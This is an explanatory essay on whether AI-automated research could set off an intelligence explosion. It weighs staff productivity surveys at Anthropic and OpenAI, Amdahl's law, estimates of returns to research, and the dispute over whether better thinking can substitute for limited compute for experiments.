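In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. But the models improved only about twice as fast.

People may be overestimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had sped them up. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found similar faults in the staff survey behind it, including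 the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was somewhat lower than 4.

But the 12 could be accurate and still fit with a doubling. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

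1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose 55% of the work of making a better model becomes 12 times faster, and the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, does not change. The whole job then goes about 2.0 times faster. If AI did that 55% instantly, the whole job would still go only 2.2 times faster.

Anthropic already had this problem when Claude began producing far more code than before and human reviewers could not keep up. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The slow 45% can therefore shrink, and the ceiling rises each time AI takes over another part of it. Training runs also get shorter if AI can make the training code more efficient, so thinking can speed up experiments, though they still have to be run.

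The same law bears on Anthropic's most quoted statistic, that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the rest of an engineer's job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the output of code only up to a fixed limit. If the rest of the job took half of the engineer's time, that limit would be twice the original output. So either the rest of the job has also sped up, or much of the new code does things that people would once have left undone. Some of it certainly does. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

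### OpenAI's interns

OpenAI published its own figures on 6 September 2026. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

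The agents still need a lot of direction. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. This is weak evidence of the gap in judgement that Anthropic tried to measure, because a decision about what to work on may take one sentence, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines. Planning would be a small fraction of the output even if agents made every decision.

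Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than ever. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot as well, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

### Grounds for doubt

Companies can make benchmark scores rise faster than ability by training their models, on purpose or not, on the kinds of question in their favourite tests. The second of METR's two readings of the 1.4 figure suggests that Anthropic does less of this than its rivals. The benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are also increasingly saturated, which leaves less room for them to show further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

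A more basic limitation is that nearly all the measured progress is on tasks with clear answers. METR restricts its main conclusion to these tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain. The surveys of self-improving programs found the same pattern, with the largest gains where a computer could check the work. In AI research, it is easy to check whether code runs faster but hard to check whether a line of work is worth another six months. An AI that gets twice as good at the first kind of question every few months may not be getting better at the second. However, much of the work of building a model consists of questions of the first kind.

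O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, applies Kelly's objection to data centres. Engineers with good AI tools can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but the experiment still needs time on a chip cluster, electricity and clean data. Faster engineers therefore only lengthen the queue for the machines. Data may be the most uneven of these limits, since models can generate their own training data for code and proofs but not for most other subjects.

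Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same objection to dispute METR's 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more research compute, since their extra ideas would be useless without a way to test them. After accounting for that extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because the number of chips used to test ideas can increase even if final training runs grow no faster than before.

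OpenAI had an accidental test of how much its researchers want chips. On 7 August, it confined work on its new model, Astra, to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allotted to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The number allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that total use dropped by only about 2%. Yudkowsky took the empty laboratories at night as a sign that most of science is not short of instruments. By the same test, OpenAI's researchers are short of chips, much as astronomers are short of telescopes, because other work quickly took up most of the chips that Astra had been using.

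## Whether better thinking can replace experiments: the dispute over computing power

OpenAI's researchers were short of chips, but each new model gives them more and better thinking. Whether this can keep AI progress speeding up depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. It also depends on how far better thinking can make up for a fixed amount of research compute, the computing power a developer spends on experiments. Researchers have made rough estimates of both, but these estimates conflict.

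### How the waits add up

Two quantities are enough to make Kruel's searchlight exact. Suppose each step makes research s times faster, and the next step takes w times as much work. Each wait is then w/s times as long as the one before. If w is smaller than s and the first wait is T, an endless series of steps takes

T(1 + w/s + (w/s)² + …) = T / (1 − w/s).

In this example, each step doubles the speed of research (s = 2) and the first wait is 12 months. If each step takes 1.5 times as much work as the last (w = 1.5), the waits add up to 48 months, even over an endless series of steps. If each step takes three times as much work (w = 3), every wait is longer than the one before and the total grows without limit.

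No real process can complete infinitely many steps in four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that each step probably has some minimum length. If a developer always needed at least three months to train and test a new model, the waits in the faster example would reach that minimum at the sixth step, and only eight steps would fit into the 48 months. Research would still be 256 times faster than at the start, and its speed would keep doubling every three months instead of at ever shorter intervals.

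The minimum time varies with the kind of improvement. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's best chip-printing machines takes decades, improving the training of models takes months, and rewriting the code around a model takes seconds. He expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon if the model stays the same. He also warns that a limited stretch of data can't show whether a process will explode.

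### Chollet's example of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks science is already an example of recursive self-improvement because it produces better tools, which improve science. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that science still advances at a roughly linear pace because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. He makes a similar case in *The Singularity is not coming*, noting that the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, he explains that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

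We can infer something about w from his claim. If the number of scientists doubles during each step but every step takes equally long, then each step must require about twice as much work as the last. An AI that doubled its own research speed at every step would be on the borderline, where the waits neither shrink nor grow. But we can learn little about s from this example, because much of the growth in scientific effort came from hiring more people.

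Yudkowsky answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His wider case for an explosion rests on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Science has had almost no returns of this kind, because today's physicists have much the same brains as Newton did. That is a good reason not to use science to forecast AI, but it doesn't give a value for s.

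It is also hard to say whether scientific progress is linear. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello replies to Chollet that civilisation's progress has already become exponential. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because every 400 points multiply those odds by ten.

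### Measuring diminishing returns

Progress is easier to measure in AI software than in science as a whole, because researchers can estimate how much less computing power each year's methods need for the same result. Economists summarise the data with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of AI research, the threshold for an explosion is r = 1. The searchlight with w = 1.5 corresponds to r = 1.7, and the one with w = 3 to r = 0.63. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects several published estimates and adds his own. The last column converts each estimate into the searchlight's w. An explosion requires w to be below 2.

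| Software | Estimate of r | Range | Work for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 2.3 times |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 and 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.8 and 1.7 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.4 times |
| Tadepalli's estimate for recent AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.9 times |

Most of the central estimates are above the threshold of 1, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But most of the ranges include 1, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

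The estimates could also be misleading. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that models of technological progress leave out how well researchers can divide up their work and recombine it. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the number of cars made, a second team that writes the same paper adds no new idea. A developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers might therefore gain much less than the historical figures suggest.

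The figures also come from years when computing power was growing fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some of the progress credited to software may have depended on that growth. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Estimating what would happen with a fixed number of chips requires treating experiments as a separate input.

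### Adding experiments to the model

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is research compute, L is the amount of thinking, and α is the weight on compute. K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The formula raises K and L to the power ρ, takes their weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

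The value of ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and enough thinking can replace any amount of compute. When ρ is a very large negative number, the scarcer input limits output, as when an air force has pilots but no planes. Economists also use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

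When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows without limit. If compute stays at 1 and the two weights are equal, the pace can never exceed

Y = (1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

At ρ = −0.2, for example, the maximum is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
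| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The maximum is very sensitive to ρ, though the early gains are not, and it is just as sensitive to the weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight on compute nearer two thirds than a half. At ρ = −0.2, raising the weight from a half to two thirds cuts the maximum from 32 to about 8.

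A fixed supply of compute also slows research long before progress reaches any maximum. For every value of ρ in the table, doubling the thinking makes research only about 1.4 times faster. If the next step takes 1.5 times as much work, the waits between steps grow from the start. At ρ = 0 with equal weights, an explosion requires r above 2 instead of above 1, and none of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high.

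This would be strong evidence against an explosion if better software improved only the thinking. If it also reduced the computing power needed per experiment at the same rate, the amounts of thinking and experimentation would double together, research would go twice as fast, and the threshold for r would return to 1.

### Four developers and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training.

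In their model, the quality of a developer's algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ F^λ, where F is the combined research effort from the production function and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Once AI can do all the thinking, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

| Compute and thinking are | Condition for an explosion |
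|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| On the borderline (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

If the two are complements, F has a maximum, so extra thinking eventually stops helping. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as more are found. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

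To estimate σ, they assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and labour that will do the job. This gives

ln(compute per employee) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, the company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee with σ = 2.58, and the same amount as before with σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking of 2.58 when they measured compute in units of calculation, which would make the two strong substitutes. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the developer's largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and thinking perfect complements.

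The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If calculations become ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. Over these years the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they responded to a falling price by buying so much more that their spending rose, as one would expect if compute were a good substitute for labour. Measuring it in experiments suggests instead that they couldn't do without it, because they kept buying it after it had become very expensive.

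The data are too weak to settle which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that shifted over time would.

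The assumption most distorts the count of experiments, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for ten years. It also makes the quantity to be explained equal to training compute divided by three and by the number of staff. Training compute is one of the explanatory variables, so the model's nearly perfect fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is no reason to believe the model.

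The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, though they report that their other checks gave qualitatively similar results. A value below 1 counts as complements, but 0.89 isn't very restrictive in practice, since it corresponds to ρ = −0.12 and, with equal weights, a maximum pace of about 300 times today's.

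### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson addressed the same question four months earlier in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide because they usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

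Davidson also finds the low maximums implausible. At ρ = −0.4, close to one estimate for American manufacturing, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI progress only about sixfold. He doubts that the true maximum is below 10. This is a judgement based on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low maximum, as Kelly presumably would.

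Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If a new algorithm trains a model of the same ability with half the computing power, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. An obvious reply is that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those because the developer uses the same improvements to make its largest model more powerful. Davidson answers that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

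That answer is good evidence against a strict limit, in which the number of large experiments alone determines the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence against a partial limit, because the number of researchers and total compute rose steeply over the same years and could have hidden the limit's effect.

Davidson also expects researchers to learn more from small experiments and extrapolate the results to large models. This works only for improvements that behave the same way at every size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which training efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. They describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the size of the training run, after which a developer has to buy more chips to gain anything. Anthropic's agents had a related problem when the supervision method they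 had developed on small models did not transfer cleanly to large ones.

Better thinkers could also choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. How much computing power this saves depends on whether one experiment can usually rule out many possibilities or only one, and nobody has measured this for AI research.

Davidson also mentions an extreme possibility, while acknowledging that it isn't feasible. Enough AIs could replace an experiment with pure thought by doing all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is possible in principle because the code and data determine an AI experiment's result. But an AI's thinking also runs on chips, and working through the arithmetic in words would use far more computing power than running the experiment.

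More practical kinds of thinking, such as coding, also use chips that could run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a lab's total compute stays fixed, using more of it to run AI researchers leaves less for their experiments.

Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would slow an explosion mainly in its later stages. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

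### New estimates in 2026

Ho (2026) argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that some earlier studies underestimated how fast software was improving, and that correcting them makes an explosion more likely. But Ho adds that these studies also ignored improvements that work best in large training runs, and accounting for those makes compute a tighter limit on an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how useful a better model would have to be to sustain self-improvement. They assume r = 1, which means that 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient. That efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next point.

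The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made research four times as productive over the same period, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, productivity rose by about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. A rise of 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Staff reported a twelvefold gain in October, but that was with a later model and only for their own work. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

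Tadepalli's estimate is more favourable to an explosion. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do each task with less and less compute. Each condition is met if its rate of return is above 1. He estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

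The compute in Tadepalli's model runs the AI researchers. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that they will run short of compute for experiments, so his 49% doesn't bear on Kelly's objection. With efficiency returns of only 1.07, even a mild shortage would stop the explosion in his central case.

### Experiments on experiments

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and propose collecting better data. Ideally, a developer would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and research compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both.

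With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the thinking speeds up research 1.37 times if ρ is −0.5, 1.41 times if ρ is 0, and 1.47 times if Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimate of 2.58 is right. No survey of managers could be precise enough to distinguish these. With a hundred times the thinking, the speed-ups would be about 3, 10 and 35 times. Using AI agents would make the experiment more informative as well as cheaper, because a company can run a hundred times as many agents but can't give a team a hundred times as many good researchers.

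Researchers have begun to build the tools for such tests. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. The system under test decides what to try, a separate agent writes and runs the code, and the experiments can use no more than 40 hours in total on one chip. A system that chooses better experiments should score higher with the same 40 hours, so the benchmark directly tests, on a small scale, whether thinking can replace compute.

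Randomly assigning the budgets is important because ordinary records can be misleading. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But an agent may keep going because its search is going well, in which case its success would explain its higher compute use. Some agents also used less than a quarter of their budget and still ran all 40 of the experiments they were allowed, because they chose methods that needed less compute.

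Small tests like these can't show how often results fail to carry over to the largest models. That requires repeating some of the experiments at full size, and only a few companies have enough chips to do so.
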